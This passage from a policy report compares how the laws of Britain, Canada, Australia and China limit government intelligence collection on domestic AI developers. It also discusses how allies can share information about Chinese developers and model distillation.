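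Chen ranked threats to China's political and ideological security first among six risks, ahead of hacking, because hostile groups could use AI to produce rumours cheaply. He also criticised foreign export controls and "closed-source ecosystems", and presented China as the more open alternative. An official making that case has reason to stress the danger of American models, so his examples may not match his ministry's private assessment.

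US allies share his worry about hacking. Martin reports that the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned in June 2026 that frontier models could change cyber operations within months. The warning was about frontier AI in general and did not compare countries. The joint test of Kimi K3 by Britain and CAISI is more useful for judging a particular Chinese developer, although it covered only hacking.

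### Limits at home in Britain, Canada, Australia and China

Like Washington, allied governments have difficulty learning about unreleased models made in their own countries. Their laws restrict secret collection in different ways, while China's law gives the state much more power over its companies.

| Country | Main law | Rule for secret collection at home |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Investigatory Powers Act 2016 | A minister issues a warrant and a judicial commissioner must approve it |
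| Canada | Communications Security Establishment Act 2019 | The signals agency may not direct foreign intelligence work at Canadians or anyone in Canada |
| Australia | Intelligence Services Act 2001 | Foreign intelligence agencies generally need a minister's authorisation to collect secretly on Australians |
| China | National Intelligence Law 2017 | Organisations and citizens must assist intelligence work |

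British law allows a minister to authorise the interception of messages at a British developer, such as Google DeepMind in London, if it is necessary and proportionate for national security. A judicial commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, must also approve the decision. The minister can authorise interception to protect the country's economic well-being, but only if national security is involved too and the information concerns people outside the British Islands. A warrant to find out how good DeepMind's next model is could therefore not be issued for purely economic reasons. Officials must also consider less intrusive methods, such as asking the company.

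Canada's signals agency is banned outright from targeting Canadians. Its governing Act counts a company incorporated in Canada as a Canadian, so the agency could not target Cohere, a developer in Toronto, to find out what it was building. The agency may read what Cohere publishes. It may also help the police or the domestic security service when they have their own legal authority, usually a court warrant. Those warrants are for crimes and security threats, so the government would normally have to learn about Cohere's research from Cohere.

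Australia's rule has a similar effect. The minister must generally be satisfied that a citizen or permanent resident is probably involved in one of a list of activities, such as working for a foreign power or threatening security, before authorising collection on them. Training a very good language model is not on the list. An agency could seek authorisation if it suspected an engineer of passing the model to a foreign service, but not just to learn about the model.

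China's law requires all organisations and citizens to help with intelligence work in accordance with the law, and it lets the agencies request that help. It also requires the agencies to respect people's rights, but a Chinese company would have little chance of resisting a request in court. Martin notes that China separately requires public AI services to pass a security review and register before launch. Beijing can therefore probably find out more about DeepSeek's unreleased models than Washington can about OpenAI's.

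This gives China an advantage in estimating the lag, because it can ask Chinese companies how long they have held a model back. It still has to guess or spy to find out the same about American companies. But a legal power to demand information helps only officials who know what to ask, and a ministry that had not recognised DeepSeek's promise in 2024 would have had little reason to question the company. DeepSeek would also have had reasons to exaggerate, since officials control its permits and can stop its staff from travelling.

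### Whether partners can fill the gaps

The laws mostly prevent governments from getting around these limits by asking allies to spy on domestic companies and share the results. US agencies may not ask a partner to do what their own rules forbid. British officials may not ask a foreign service to intercept the communications of someone in the British Islands unless they already have a British warrant covering that person. Australian law generally requires the minister's authorisation before an agency asks a foreign partner to collect secretly on an Australian. In Canada, a Federal Court judge found in 2013 that the domestic security service had failed to tell the court it was asking allies to help intercept the communications of Canadians abroad.

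The laws are less restrictive about information that a partner collects for its own purposes and then volunteers. OpenAI is a foreign company to Britain, so British agencies could in principle get legal authority to collect on it and then offer what they learned to a US agency. The US agency would still need a lawful reason to keep the information. Britain would also risk its closest intelligence relationship for information that US officials could request from OpenAI.

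Allies can share information about Chinese developers more easily, because they can exchange tests of released models, customs records and satellite images without collecting on their own citizens. The September advisory calls for allied nations to share information about distillation too. If the same reseller had accounts with an American company and a cloud service in London, investigators could compare their records and see more of the Chinese customer's work than either company could alone.
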